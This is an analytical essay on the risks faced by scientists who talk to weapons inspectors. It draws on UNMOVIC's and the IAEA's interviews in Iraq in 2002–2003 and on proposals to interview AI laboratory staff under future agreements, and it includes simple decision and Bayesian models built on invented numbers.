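# The Safety and Careers of Scientists Who Cooperate with Weapons Inspectors

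## What a scientist risks by talking to inspectors

Weapons inspectors work for inspectorates, bodies that check whether a state is keeping an obligation to give up or limit certain weapons. Two that come up often in this subject are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that nuclear material and activities are peaceful, and the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which inspected Iraq for chemical, biological and missile programmes from November 2002 to March 2003. Inspectors visit sites, take samples, read records, and interview the scientists, engineers and officials who did the work being inspected.

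Weapons inspectors routinely interview people. The IAEA combines interviews with on-site inspections, an approach that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls the gold standard in arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors an explicit right to interview a facility's staff, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. But according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, neither the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the IAEA's safeguards would protect an informant from government retaliation, so any protection would have to come from the state's own law.

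This question now applies to AI because proposed agreements to limit AI development would have inspectors interview laboratory staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for instance, proposes interviews in neutral places with guarantees of privacy and safety, and rates them feasible within a year.

### Why inspectors need people

Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA and later UNMOVIC, said in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*, recorded in June 2003, that interviews matter more when a state has no documents to show. Iraq claimed to have destroyed its banned weapons in 1991 and could not prove it on paper, but it could name people who had taken part. Blix reasoned that a government might destroy the weapons and the records without destroying all the people. He thought interviews would have been the most promising line of work had the inspections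 continued. He also credited conversations with a senior figure in Iraq's atomic energy commission for the IAEA's biggest discoveries about the earlier nuclear programme.

An interview can be useful even when nobody confesses. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that people who have agreed to lie may struggle to do it convincingly, so inspectors can look for inconsistencies. They also suggest asking employees to check their employer's official declarations. An engineer who has never heard of a secret project may still notice that the declaration misdescribes her own work.

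A scientist's testimony is useful to inspectors only if the scientist is willing to depart from the official account. A frightened scientist in a state that is hiding weapons will repeat that account, and so will an honest scientist in a state that has disarmed. The inspector hears the same words from both and cannot tell which to believe. Fear therefore makes honest testimony less convincing, and a government that has complied loses some of the best proof it could offer.

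For this reason, inspectors ask to interview scientists in private, with no official from the inspected state or the scientist's employer present and no recording given to either. Otherwise a minder, an official representing the inspected state, sits in. Blix told reporters in January 2003 that interviews with minders present were "not useless", according to RFE/RL, but that Iraq was a totalitarian country and he did not want interviews in which people were intimidated.

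### Interviewee, whistleblower, defector, spy

An interviewee is someone inspectors have asked to question, who did not volunteer and may have nothing to report. A whistleblower chooses to report a suspected violation. Baker and colleagues distinguish the two by intention, because an interviewee may also reveal a violation, but by accident. A chemist who decides halfway through a routine interview to mention a second laboratory has become a whistleblower, and nobody outside the room can tell when that happened.

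A defector leaves a state's control and gives information to another state. Defectors depend on their new hosts' goodwill, which gives them a motive to offer something interesting. Blix observed that intelligence professionals treat defectors' information very cautiously, and he thought the Iraqi affair proved them right. A spy covertly gathers or passes on secrets for a foreign intelligence service, usually while keeping their job. Spies work without the target state's permission, whereas inspectors normally hold interviews with the state's consent, however grudging.

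A security service knows too little to tell which of these four definitions fits a scientist. It knows only that someone who holds secrets has spent an hour alone with foreigners, and it has no record of the conversation. Blix recalled that Iraqi officials sometimes accused UNMOVIC's inspectors of being spies and complained that some of their questions were not legitimate.

Foreign governments can make the suspicion reasonable. Nadis reported in *Spiriting away scientists* that the Bush administration asked UNMOVIC to court defections aggressively, and that some American officials favoured removing weapons experts from Iraq by force if they would not leave. Blix refused, but an Iraqi official who followed the news still had some grounds to read an invitation to an interview abroad as an invitation to defect. More recently, Scher lists interviews with AI researchers both as a separate verification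 measure and, under intelligence gathering, as a form of human intelligence.

Russian criminal law shows how a statute can blur the categories. In 2012 Russia's parliament adopted a definition of treason that included assistance to an international organisation if its aim was to harm Russia, as Human Rights Watch reported in *Russia: New Treason Law Threatens Rights* (2012). JURIST's *Russia opens unprecedented number of treason cases in 2023* (2023) gives the law's later wording, which covers citizens who learn state secrets through service, work or study and then give them to an "international or foreign organization" or its representatives.

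 The same wording, as JURIST gives it, does not require that the recipient be an intelligence service.

*Treason*, a page from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), describes two later changes to Russian law that increased the risk. In July 2022 Russia made "confidential cooperation" with a foreign state or an international or foreign organisation a crime, and in April 2023 it raised the maximum sentence for treason from 20 years to life. Confidential cooperation carries up to eight years in prison (The Moscow Times, 2022) and requires helping the foreign party to act against Russia's interests. According to Mediazona's *Russia's "treason-lite" law* (2025), the vague wording of the 2022 law can make it even easier to break than the treason law.

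The IAEA is an international organisation, and a private interview is confidential by design. A Russian court would probably not convict someone for an interview that Russia had agreed to, since the defence could argue that it served Russia's interests. But a scientist deciding whether to talk has to consider that a prosecutor might argue otherwise.

### Where the harm comes from

The most obvious danger is the scientist's own state, which mainly threatens those who talk. A reprisal is any harm done to people or their relatives because they cooperated, or were thought to have cooperated, and it can range from a lost security clearance to prison or death. Iraqi scientists faced threats of reprisal in 2002 and 2003, and Iran has executed scientists as spies. Suspicion is enough to bring a reprisal, and an interviewee who kept every secret cannot prove it afterwards.

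A foreign state that wants the programme stopped may also attack scientists, but it targets them because they are known as experts, as in the killings of Iranian nuclear scientists. A scientist who has never met an inspector is therefore about as exposed as one who has. Talking could still add slightly to the risk, because an interview schedule shows whom the inspectors consider important and, if leaked, could serve as a list of targets.

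Employers can punish scientists for talking to inspectors. The draft agreement on superintelligence would forbid reprisals including dismissal, demotion, blacklisting and loss of benefits, and would void any non-disclosure contract that limited a protected report. If an agreement shuts down a field of research, however, its specialists lose their work whether or not they cooperate.

An attack on a scientist because of their expertise may also kill relatives in the same car. More often, relatives are in danger because the scientist talks to inspectors, since a government can reach them when it cannot reach the scientist. This is why plans for relocation (moving a person to another country for protection, temporarily or permanently) usually include the family. TIME's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* reported that the UN resolution behind the Iraq inspections allowed inspectors to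 take scientists and their families abroad. The IAEA (2002) listed the families' consent among the matters to settle first. A foreign visa is also useless without exit permission, which is the home state's consent to a person leaving.

### A simple model of the decision

An expected-value calculation can combine these dangers. A scientist who knows something the inspectors would want to hear places some value *V* on speaking, whether from conscience, belief in the treaty or hope of a reward. The authorities have a probability *p* of identifying the scientist as the source and, if they do, a probability *q* of retaliating. *L* is the loss from that reprisal, including harm to family.

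After speaking, the scientist may stay unidentified (probability 1 − *p*), or the authorities may identify the scientist and do nothing (*p* × (1 − *q*)), or they may identify the scientist and retaliate (*p* × *q*). Only the last outcome brings the loss. The scientist therefore speaks if

*V* > *p* × *q* × *L*

The numbers in this example are all invented. An engineer values speaking at 10. Only two people could have told the inspectors about a hidden workshop, so *p* is 0.5, and the engineer estimates *q* at 0.4. The loss is 200, made up of 20 for the job, 100 for prison and 80 for harm to relatives. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × 200 = 40, four times the value of speaking, so the engineer stays silent.

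| Protection (invented numbers) | *p* | *q* | *L* | Expected loss | Speaks if *V* = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.4 | 200 | 40 | No |
| Confidentiality: ten possible sources, not two | 0.1 | 0.4 | 200 | 8 | Yes |
| Deterrence of reprisals | 0.5 | 0.2 | 200 | 20 | No |
| Job guarantee at home | 0.5 | 0.4 | 180 | 36 | No |
| Relocation with household, no job abroad | 1 | 0.4 | 20 | 8, plus a certain 20 | No |
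| Relocation with household and a job abroad | 1 | 0.4 | 20 | 8 | Yes |

Confidentiality lowers *p* by enlarging the anonymity set, the group of people who could have been the source. Baker and colleagues propose that employers regularly send various relevant employees to a building secured by the inspectors, and that every visit last equally long so that a visitor with a lot to tell does not stand out. Extra visitors help only if they could plausibly have known the secret. If only two people knew about the workshop, there are still only two suspects after fifty interviews. The method also fails if the government is willing to punish every suspect.

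Deterrence lowers *q* by threatening the state or employer with serious consequences for a reprisal. In the example, deterrence alone would work only if it pushed *q* below 0.1. Smaller measures can succeed together because the terms multiply. With five possible sources (*p* = 0.2) and *q* at 0.2, the expected loss is 8.

A job guarantee removes one part of *L*. That may solve the whole problem for someone whose worst fear is dismissal, but it barely matters for the engineer. Relocation removes much more of *L* because the state can no longer imprison the engineer or reach the household. It leaves 20 for the parents and siblings who stayed. Relocation also raises *p* to 1, because the departure reveals who the source was. The engineer is also certain to lose the old job, so relocation works here only if it comes with a new post.

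All of these protections are less likely to be enough when the possible loss is very large. If the engineer fears for a child's life, *L* is 2,000, and *q* is still 0.4, then *p* has to fall below 0.0125, which takes more than eighty equally plausible sources.

The model leaves out the danger of being known as an expert. If a foreign intelligence service would try to kill an engineer whether or not the engineer talks, that risk doesn't affect the decision to talk. Confidential interviews and job guarantees don't reduce it, but bodyguards or secrecy about who works on what might.

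The scientist's own estimates of *p*, *q* and *L* are the ones that count. If an engineer thinks a room is bugged, *p* does not change, even if the inspectorate has secured the room perfectly. An interviewee with nothing to report gains nothing from a private interview and may still come under suspicion after it. A minder is useful to that person as a witness that no secrets passed. So an inspector who hears a scientist ask for a minder learns very little about whether the scientist is hiding anything.

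## Iraq, 2002–2003: interviews under threat

The record of scientists asking for a minder at interviews is unusually detailed for UNMOVIC's three and a half months in Iraq, because its spokesman in Baghdad regularly announced requests and refusals. In April 2003, after Saddam Hussein's government had fallen, Blix told the Security Council that such interviews had always been "somewhat problematic" because people knew what a brutal regime wanted them to say, which might influence their answers (*Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*, 2003).

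### The right to a private interview

UNMOVIC's predecessor, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), also interviewed Iraqi scientists when it worked in Iraq from 1991 to 1998. Its inspectors sometimes questioned people in groups of 25 with minders present, according to a report that Dawn carried in December 2002. Rihab Taha, a senior figure in the biological weapons programme, often burst into tears or shouted at them. Iraqi officials also bugged the inspectors' hotels and offices, as Squassoni (2003) notes in *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress. UNSCOM still found interviews extremely useful, above all on biological weapons, where it had few other sources, according to a January 2003 brief by John Scarlett, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, later described the brief.

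The Security Council tried to deal with the minders in resolution 1441, adopted on 8 November 2002. Paragraph 5 gave UNMOVIC the right to interview officials and anyone else "at its sole discretion", inside or outside Iraq, with or without Iraqi observers (UNMOVIC, *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman*, 2003). UNMOVIC could also demand the names of people who had worked on the weapons programmes.

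Under the resolution, false statements in Iraq's weapons declaration and a failure to cooperate fully would be a "further material breach" of Iraq's obligations, and the United States was threatening war. Diplomats quoted in the Dawn report believed that Iraq's refusal to identify its experts or hand them over for questioning would be the last provocation needed to justify an invasion.

UNMOVIC's right to interview scientists without a minder present bound the Iraqi state, but a scientist could still decline to attend.

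### Fourteen interviews out of 54

The IAEA was the first to hold formal interviews, and by mid-January 2003 it had held two. Iraqi officials attended both at the interviewees' request. One interview, in December, was with Kathem Mujbel, a metallurgist. The IAEA's team knew that he had played no part in Iraq's old nuclear programme, and the information of interest he gave them was not classified. But a press statement about the interview mentioned aluminium tubes, whose purchase the IAEA was investigating. The next day the IAEA published a statement that had to explain that nobody was accusing Iraq of running a secret nuclear programme.

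UNMOVIC asked Iraq for its list of names on 12 December. Iraq's reply at the end of the month left out people it had named in an earlier declaration.

Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, visited Baghdad on 19 and 20 January, and Iraq promised them it would "encourage" people to accept private interviews. Three days later General Hossam Mohammed Amin, Iraq's chief liaison with the inspectors, said his government had done its best to push the scientists. Fox News reported that about half a dozen had refused to talk without Iraqi officials present.

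On 25 January two more people refused UNMOVIC interviews because it would not let them bring a witness, and UNMOVIC cancelled the interviews. The same day, at a site in the north, another person refused to speak to an IAEA team alone. The IAEA held the interview anyway with an Iraqi official in the room, according to a joint statement on its website (IAEA 2003). By 28 January UNMOVIC had asked 16 people for private interviews and had held none, according to the next joint statement (IAEA 2003). *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says* (UN News) gave the number of people as 13. Two more scientists refused on 30 January, as Fisher (2003) reported in *2 More Iraq Scientists Reject Private Interviews With Inspectors*.

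The first private interviews took place on 6 and 7 February, just before Blix and ElBaradei returned to Baghdad, after three people who had earlier refused UNMOVIC's terms accepted them. One senior scientist talked for about four hours and a missile expert for two and a half, according to UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward*. Blix told the Council that the three interviews had been informative.

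Then the acceptances stopped again. Reuters reported on 18 February that UNMOVIC's total was still three. Some people now came without a companion but wanted to tape the conversation, which UNMOVIC considered unacceptable. UN News' *As UN inspections continue, proposed interviews with 2 more Iraqis fall through* (2003) describes a biologist and a missile expert who both kept their appointments but rejected the terms; the biologist also objected to the location.

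By 7 March ten people had given interviews on UNMOVIC's terms, seven of them in the previous week. On 11 March a chemical researcher insisted on a tape recorder, and UNMOVIC called off the interview. According to the IAEA (2003), it was the fifth interview since 28 February to fail over an interviewee's condition, while nine were held in the same period. UNMOVIC left Iraq a week later. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* lists its final totals as 54 private interviews requested and 14 held.

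| Date in 2003 | People UNMOVIC had asked | Private interviews held | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 16 | 0 | IAEA |
| End of February | 28 | 3 | UNMOVIC |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 | Blix |
| 18 March (withdrawal) | 54 | 14 | Arms Control Association |

Three of the first 28 requests succeeded, then roughly 11 of the next 26, though UNMOVIC may have asked some people twice. Amin had presented the refusals as the scientists' own choice, which is hard to believe of three people who all reversed themselves just before the two chief inspectors visited. Either officials told them to accept, or they saw that accepting had become safe. Blix thought Iraq seemed to have encouraged people to drop their demands for minders and tapes, but he doubted that anyone inside Iraq could be free of pressure and planned to ask for interviews abroad.

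The IAEA counted separately and was less strict. It interviewed 17 people at places of its own choosing. They first insisted on an Iraqi observer, then agreed to come alone if someone taped the interview, and eventually two of them spoke alone and untaped. The IAEA reported, in a passage that the Iraq Inquiry quotes, that most of the interviews significantly improved its understanding of Iraq's nuclear capabilities. The two inspectorates probably needed different things. ElBaradei held that the IAEA had eliminated Iraq's nuclear programme by 1998, so his inspectors mainly wanted to know what had happened since, and an engineer could explain a purchase of tubes while being taped. Iraq could not document its destruction of chemical and biological weapons, and UNMOVIC was asking people to vouch for it, so it mattered much more whether they were free to contradict their government.

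### Documented threats and alleged ones

Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, offered an explanation for the refusals in a speech in New York on 23 January 2003. He said the United States knew "from multiple sources" that Saddam had ordered every scientist who cooperated in an interview to be killed, along with the scientist's family. He also accused Iraq of coaching scientists on what to say and of sending intelligence officers to pose as scientists.

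In Fox News's report of the speech, Wolfowitz named none of his sources and gave no date for the order. The British government shared part of his suspicion. A week earlier, Scarlett had described measures Iraq was taking to stop interviews from uncovering banned activity. But Scarlett's brief was also a pre-war intelligence assessment, so it can't serve as a later check on the American assessment.

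Evidence that emerged after the invasion bears only indirectly on the claim. When Blix described the pressure on interviewees in April 2003, he said they were aware of the regime's wishes but mentioned no order. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the invasion, questioned former officials and heard about a different instruction. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had been Saddam's science adviser, said that Saddam told the directors of state companies to stop key weapons scientists from leaving the country. Jafar was in a position to know, but his account concerns emigration in the early 1990s and includes no threat to kill.

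The interview record also partly tests Wolfowitz's claim. Fourteen people eventually gave private interviews to UNMOVIC, which would be surprising if they had all believed that any cooperation meant death for their families. The record fits better with an order against *revealing secrets*, since a scientist could then attend, repeat the official account and go home. It also fits better with an order that Iraq relaxed in February, or with the government choosing who would accept. The fourteen interviews are therefore slight evidence against the broadest reading of the claim and hardly any evidence against a narrower one.

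The best-documented reason for fear was the killing of Hussein Kamel seven years earlier. Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes and was very likely the second most powerful man in the country by 1990. On 9 August 1995 he fled to Jordan with his brother and their wives and children. Squassoni called what he revealed there "an intelligence windfall". In February 1996 the families returned to Iraq, supposedly because Saddam had promised a pardon. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the authorities separated the brothers from their families and put them under house arrest. Within days their wives, Saddam's daughters, divorced them. Members of their tribe then came to the house to reclaim "tribal honor", and Kamel, his brother, their father, their sister and her children died in the shoot-out. Saddam endorsed the killings, though he claimed that he would have prevented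 them if he had known.

Kamel was a defector with no technical training who had once controlled Saddam's security services, and he left partly because of a feud with Saddam's son Uday. His death therefore doesn't show what the state would have done to a microbiologist who answered UNMOVIC's questions at a Baghdad hotel. But any Iraqi scientist could see that relatives had died along with the man who talked, and that the government's assurance of safety had been worthless. When the same government announced in January 2003 that it now encouraged private interviews, a scientist had good reason to wait and see what happened to the first people who agreed.

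### Why an innocent scientist might want a minder

UNMOVIC found documents on uranium enrichment hidden in a private home because of a tip from an intelligence agency. If inspectors had privately interviewed several enrichment specialists a few days before the search, every one of them would have been a suspect, and no minder could have testified that they had said nothing about the house.

In the earlier model, *p* is the chance that the authorities identify the scientist as the source. A witness or a tape brings *p* close to zero for a scientist who says nothing forbidden and close to one for a scientist who reveals a secret. The demand for a tape therefore suits anyone who has decided to reveal nothing, whether they have nothing to reveal or know a great deal and are too frightened to say so.

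Scientists may also have wanted recordings to protect themselves against the inspectors' version of a conversation, as the press statement about Mujbel suggests. He had talked about unclassified matters, and within a day the inspectors had publicly connected him with one of the most sensitive questions in the dispute.

Giving up the minder could also be dangerous. If scientists may bring a witness and almost all do, one who doesn't attracts attention, and a security officer will wonder what that person wanted to say. Even a scientist who wanted to talk freely had a reason to ask for a witness. This may be why UNMOVIC's first 16 requests all failed. It would also explain how official encouragement could raise the number of acceptances without making anyone feel much safer. Once the government had publicly asked people to go in alone, doing so no longer suggested disloyalty.

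Resolution 1441 could have helped scientists because it let UNMOVIC choose the interview format. A scientist could have told the security services that the inspectors allowed no alternative. In practice, UNMOVIC asked for consent and cancelled the interview if the scientist refused, so each scientist interviewed had to personally agree to have no witness present.

### What the refusals were evidence of

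Fear on this scale makes silence hard to interpret. Bayes' rule gives the weight that a refusal should carry:

odds of hidden weapons after a refusal = odds before it × P(refusal | weapons) ÷ P(refusal | no weapons)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable a refusal is if the state is hiding weapons with how probable it is if the state has none. If frightened scientists would refuse in either case, the ratio is close to one, and a refusal barely changes the odds that the state is hiding weapons.

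In an example with invented numbers, an analyst starts out 70 per cent sure that Iraq has hidden weapons, which is odds of 7 to 3. She thinks a scientist would refuse an interview with probability 0.95 if there were weapons and 0.85 if there were none. One refusal therefore multiplies her odds by about 1.12, raising her confidence from 70 to 72 per cent.

She might then make the much larger mistake of treating 16 refusals as independent pieces of evidence. She would multiply by 1.12 sixteen times and end up 93 per cent sure. But the 16 people lived under one government, faced the same danger, and may well have heard about one another's decisions. If they all refused for the same reason, she learns almost nothing new from the sixteenth refusal.

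If Saddam had threatened to kill scientists and their families for cooperating, as Wolfowitz claimed, nearly all scientists would have refused, whether or not there was anything to hide. An effective threat would therefore have made the refusals weak evidence of hidden weapons. The order itself would have been evidence, since a government with secret weapons has more reason to issue one, but outsiders couldn't check whether Saddam had given it.

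Many people in 2003 were less cautious than this. Squassoni describes a school of thought that treated obstruction of the inspectors as a hint or even proof of concealment, took little reassurance from cooperation, and saw a failure to find weapons as showing only the limits of inspection. She quotes Condoleezza Rice, then the US national security adviser, who said in March 2002 of Saddam's resistance to inspections that "obviously he's got something to hide". Scarlett wrote that interviews might "uncover gaps in Iraq's cover story", assuming there was one. American officials told the press that intimidation lay behind the refusals. They were probably right, but intimidation was doubtful evidence that Iraq had weapons.

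Blix was more careful, telling the Council on 14 February that one "must not jump to the conclusion" that the weapons Iraq could not account for still existed, but that nobody could rule out the possibility.

A serious counterargument is that if Iraq's government had really disarmed, it should have begged its scientists to talk, because it faced invasion and they were its best witnesses. ElBaradei made roughly this argument in Baghdad when he urged Iraq's leaders to tell scientists that private interviews were in the national interest. South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons and then cooperated wholeheartedly with the IAEA for two years. On this view, the relevant evidence was that Iraq's government had created the fear and was slow to address it. A government with weapons was surely more likely to behave this way, so the likelihood ratio was above one.

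But a disarmed Iraq also had motives for keeping its scientists quiet. Saddam's presidential secretary told the Iraq Survey Group that Iraq was to destroy everything except the knowledge, which would be used to rebuild the weapons programmes later. The regime most wanted to protect the scientists who had that knowledge. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* also records Iraq's complaint that UNSCOM cared more about collecting intelligence than about disarmament. Saddam may therefore have had something to hide, as Rice said, but not what she thought it was. Even a leader who sincerely wanted his scientists to speak could not have undone decades of fear in the few weeks between the promise to "encourage" them and the invasion.

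Searches after the invasion found no stockpiles. UNMOVIC had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its programmes, according to the United Nations (2003) summary of its final inspection report. The Iraq Survey Group reported that Saddam had ordered the destruction of large numbers of undeclared weapons in July 1991 and had put Hussein Kamel in charge of it. Iraq kept no proper record of the destruction. It was still in violation in 2003, when UNMOVIC supervised the destruction of 72 missiles that exceeded the permitted range, although Iraq had declared those missiles itself.

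This outcome allows a rough estimate of how often scientists refuse when there is no stockpile to hide. Forty of UNMOVIC's 54 requests (74 per cent) produced no private interview. Even if every scientist in a state with hidden weapons refused, a refusal would be weak evidence of those weapons at Iraqi rates, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.35. That would raise the analyst's estimate from 70 to 76 per cent. In January, when every request failed, the ratio could not have been much above one. These figures come from one country, and some of the 40 requests may have failed only because time ran out. Nobody could have calculated the ratio in January 2003.

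On the analyst's original figures, an acceptance would have been far more informative than a refusal. She gave a scientist a 5 per cent chance of agreeing if Iraq had weapons and a 15 per cent chance if it had none, so a single acceptance would have cut her confidence that it had weapons from 70 to 44 per cent. An acceptance arranged by the government would have been weaker evidence, and what the scientist then said would have mattered more than the acceptance itself. By the end, Iraq had handed over 31 lists of names. The destruction of its anthrax was one of the most important open questions, and the lists included people who had helped with it, but UNMOVIC had to withdraw before it could interview them.

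## Iraq, 2002–2003: offers to take scientists and their families abroad

On 7 March 2003, eleven days before UNMOVIC left Iraq, Blix told the Security Council that he intended to request interviews outside Iraq "shortly", according to the Iraq Inquiry. He had been free to do so for four months under paragraph 5 of UN Security Council Resolution 1441, which allowed UNMOVIC and the IAEA to interview people abroad and to "facilitate the travel of those interviewed and family members".

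Neither inspectorate seems to have interviewed anyone abroad. No such interviews had taken place by 18 January, according to an agency report in Dawn. Blix (2003) told the Council in *Disarming Iraq* that UNMOVIC carried out its last inspections on 17 March and that its international staff left the next day. His requests therefore had very little time to succeed. The Iraq Inquiry found that the IAEA had settled how interviews abroad would work before inspections stopped. But in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from PNNL, an American national laboratory, an IAEA veteran identified only as Jacques, who had conducted dozens of interviews in Iraq, described what would have happened "if we had started to implement that action", which suggests that the IAEA never did.

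Paragraph 5 also required Iraq to provide access to people wherever the inspectors chose. Together with the power to interview people abroad, this in effect required Iraq to let them leave. TIME reported that the Council would treat any interference as a possible trigger for military action. But no scientist had to go, no country had to take one in, and the resolution did not define "family members".

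### The plan for Cyprus

In early January 2003, TIME's sources said that UNMOVIC would start inviting scientists to Cyprus within days. The Irish Times' *Inspectors to talk to Iraqi scientists in Cyprus* reported that the inspectors already rented hotel space in the coastal town of Larnaca, within walking distance of the airport, and that a UN aircraft flew between Larnaca and Baghdad every week. Cypriot officials expected the scientists and their families to stay in the same hotel.

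The Mail & Guardian's *US set to win battle over Iraqi scientists* (2003) reported that Cyprus's foreign minister, Ioannis Cassoulides, would not object to hosting Iraqi scientists "as long as they only stay for a few days", and called their arrival a high security risk. Cyprus also refused to grant them asylum, though Britain and the United States had offered to take them. The UN had also considered Jordan and Turkey for a group of 42 scientists and their families, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus would facilitate UN in Iraqi scientist interviews* (2002). Cassoulides mentioned informal contacts with the UN, but Cyprus said it had received no request.

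The inspectors would also have had to decide whom to invite. The Iraq Inquiry found that Britain gave them a database of about 6,000 names, but it contained little about who had worked on weapons since 1991, so Britain was also preparing a shortlist of priority candidates. Such a shortlist is dangerous for the people on it, because if inspectors fly out only the scientists they suspect of knowing something, the security services can tell from an invitation whom to watch. Inviting extra people at random would make each invitation less revealing, but every extra person would need a flight, a room and protection for their family.

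Obtaining consent was harder still. In December 2002 the IAEA's spokesman said that one problem to solve was the exposure scientists would receive by leaving. IslamWeb's *Iraqi Scientist Denounces Inspectors But Supplies Them with Alarming Documents* (2003) reports that Iraqi officials said they would let a scientist go if he consented. Consenting carried a risk that declining did not, because it let the government know that the scientist wanted to take his family abroad and talk to inspectors without a minder. Even an informal question soon reached the government and the newspapers. On 9 January General Amin, Iraq's chief liaison with the inspectors, announced that one inspector had asked orally about taking a scientist out, and that "nobody is ready to go outside for an interview".

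A Cypriot official thought the UN was keeping its dates secret so that it could move quickly. Secrecy would not have helped much if Iraq had to approve each departure, and it would have been hard to keep once relatives were involved.

Before Christmas, Blix had said that it was impractical to take out extended families as well as immediate ones, yet the government could use anyone left behind to put pressure on the scientist. In an invented example, a scientist has a spouse and three children, both spouses' parents are alive, and the couple have six siblings between them, each married with three children. The household has five people and the extended family, including the household, has 39. For 42 such scientists, the inspectors would have had to move 210 people if they took only households and 1,638 if they took extended families. Taking extended families would also require 18 adults in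 each family to agree to leave, and any one of them could reveal the plan.

### Faleh Hamza's refusal

Faleh Hamza, an Iraqi physicist, said that an inspector had proposed a way to bypass the officials. Hamza, whom some reports call Faleh Hassan, had a doctorate from Edinburgh and had worked for Iraq's atomic energy agency until 1994. He directed Al-Razi, a factory that developed lasers for the Iraqi military. On 16 January 2003 inspectors searched his home in Baghdad for six hours. They also visited another scientist's house that day, and these were their first unannounced visits to private homes.

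According to Hamza, an American inspector asked him, "Are you seeking an alternative?" while an Iraqi official accompanying them was away for three minutes. He said she suggested that he could leave Iraq by taking his wife abroad for medical treatment. Hamza told reporters that his wife had diabetes, kidney stones and high blood pressure, and that the inspector offered to arrange her care, but he refused (*UN team 'acted like Mafia', says Iraqi scientist*, The Independent). Two days after the search, he denounced "the methods of the mafia" to journalists outside his house and said he would not leave Iraq even if his own government told him to.

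ElBaradei answered some of Hamza's complaints that same day. He denied that the search had been disrespectful and asked why Hamza kept official documents at home. The roughly 3,000 pages that inspectors took seemed to concern laser enrichment, a way of preparing uranium for nuclear use, though ElBaradei stressed that they were not a smoking gun. His reported replies did not address the alleged offer, so the only evidence for it is Hamza's account.

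The offer is plausible, since Washington was pressing for scientists to leave and a medical trip would have given the departure the innocent explanation it needed. But Hamza was in danger as soon as the inspector spoke, because an Iraqi official knew that he had been alone with an American and did not know what she had said. Whether Hamza was loyal, tempted or making the story up, his safest course was to tell everyone that he had turned her down. We can therefore infer little about what he wanted from his public refusal, but it is good evidence that inspectors can't safely sound out a scientist in a house full of officials, because the scientist has to account for the conversation afterwards.

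Hamza's papers turned out to be less alarming than they had looked. The Iraq Inquiry records that documents, apparently these, had "not added to IAEA knowledge". Blix later told Arms Control Today that a cache found after an intelligence tip, also apparently his, might have been part of a wider effort to hide records or the work of one scientist who had taken it home.

### Washington, Blix and ElBaradei

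The American case for taking scientists out of Iraq began with their safety. President Bush said in October 2002 that witnesses must be free to bring their families with them, to put them all beyond the reach of Saddam's "terror and murder". Five arms control experts quoted his speech with approval in a letter to senators, which the Institute for Science and International Security (2002) published. They also quoted Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, who said that UNSCOM had never had access to people who could speak freely, except in the rare cases of defection. He thought that with 100 green cards to hand out, it "could have quickly accounted for the weapons programs".

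The letter gave a second reason, unrelated to interviews, which was that resettling even a few dozen nuclear scientists would "devastate" Saddam's ability to rebuild his nuclear programme. This was probably true, but it gave Iraq a reason to oppose the journeys even if the country had no weapons left. The Iraq Survey Group later heard that the regime wanted to keep its scientists' knowledge for the future.

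At a press conference on 15 November 2002, Blix said that he understood the American case for interviews abroad and that defectors had been a very important source. But he doubted that inspectors could take people out if the Iraqi government would not let them go, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*. Nadis reported that when the US government asked him to encourage defections, Blix answered that his inspectors would not abduct anyone and were not "serving as a defection agency", and that his team was "in nobody's pocket".

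Blix had good grounds for refusing to recruit defectors or remove scientists by force. UNMOVIC needed Iraq's cooperation at every site it visited, and Iraqi officials already accused its inspectors of spying. Recruiting defectors for Washington would have made that accusation fair. Removing scientists by force would also have failed to produce candid testimony, because a scientist taken to Cyprus against his will, with relatives in Baghdad, would have had strong reason to repeat the official account.

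ElBaradei was more open to the idea. In December he said he was willing to hold interviews outside Iraq if the scientists were guaranteed either asylum or a safe return home. An inspectorate can't grant asylum, so another government had to offer it. Only Iraq could guarantee a safe return, and its promise might not be reliable, since Hussein Kamel had been killed after returning from Jordan under a promised pardon.

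Blix and ElBaradei also faced criticism for doing too little. Khidhir Hamza (not Faleh Hamza), a former director of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, complained in the Taipei Times in February 2003 that neither had pressed for interviews abroad, although both knew these were "the only safe way to conduct effective inquiries". He had a point about the delay. In early January Amin could still say that Iraq had received no official request, and in March Blix was still only planning to make one. But Khidhir Hamza also wrote that Iraqi security officials constantly tracked where the scientists' relatives were. If so, they could have found any relatives who stayed behind, and an interview abroad would not have been safe for the whole family.

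Jacques, the IAEA veteran, rejected the idea because, he said, scientists interviewed abroad would "leave their whole family behind" and be no freer to speak than before. He overstated this, since the resolution allowed families to travel too, but his objection still applies to relatives who were not taken along.

We can test the competing positions with the model from the first section, in which an engineer valued speaking at 10 and faced an expected loss of 40 for speaking at home. If she returns home after a few days in Cyprus and the authorities treat the trip itself as proof that she talked, the probability *p* that they identify her as the source rises from 0.5 to 1, and her expected loss doubles to 80. Without asylum, the Cyprus plan could therefore have been more dangerous than an interview in a Baghdad hotel.

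With asylum and a job abroad for the engineer, and with her household beside her, the calculation depends on the relatives who stay. If *R* is the harm she expects them to suffer in a reprisal, and the probability of a reprisal is still 0.4, she speaks only if

10 > 0.4 × *R*

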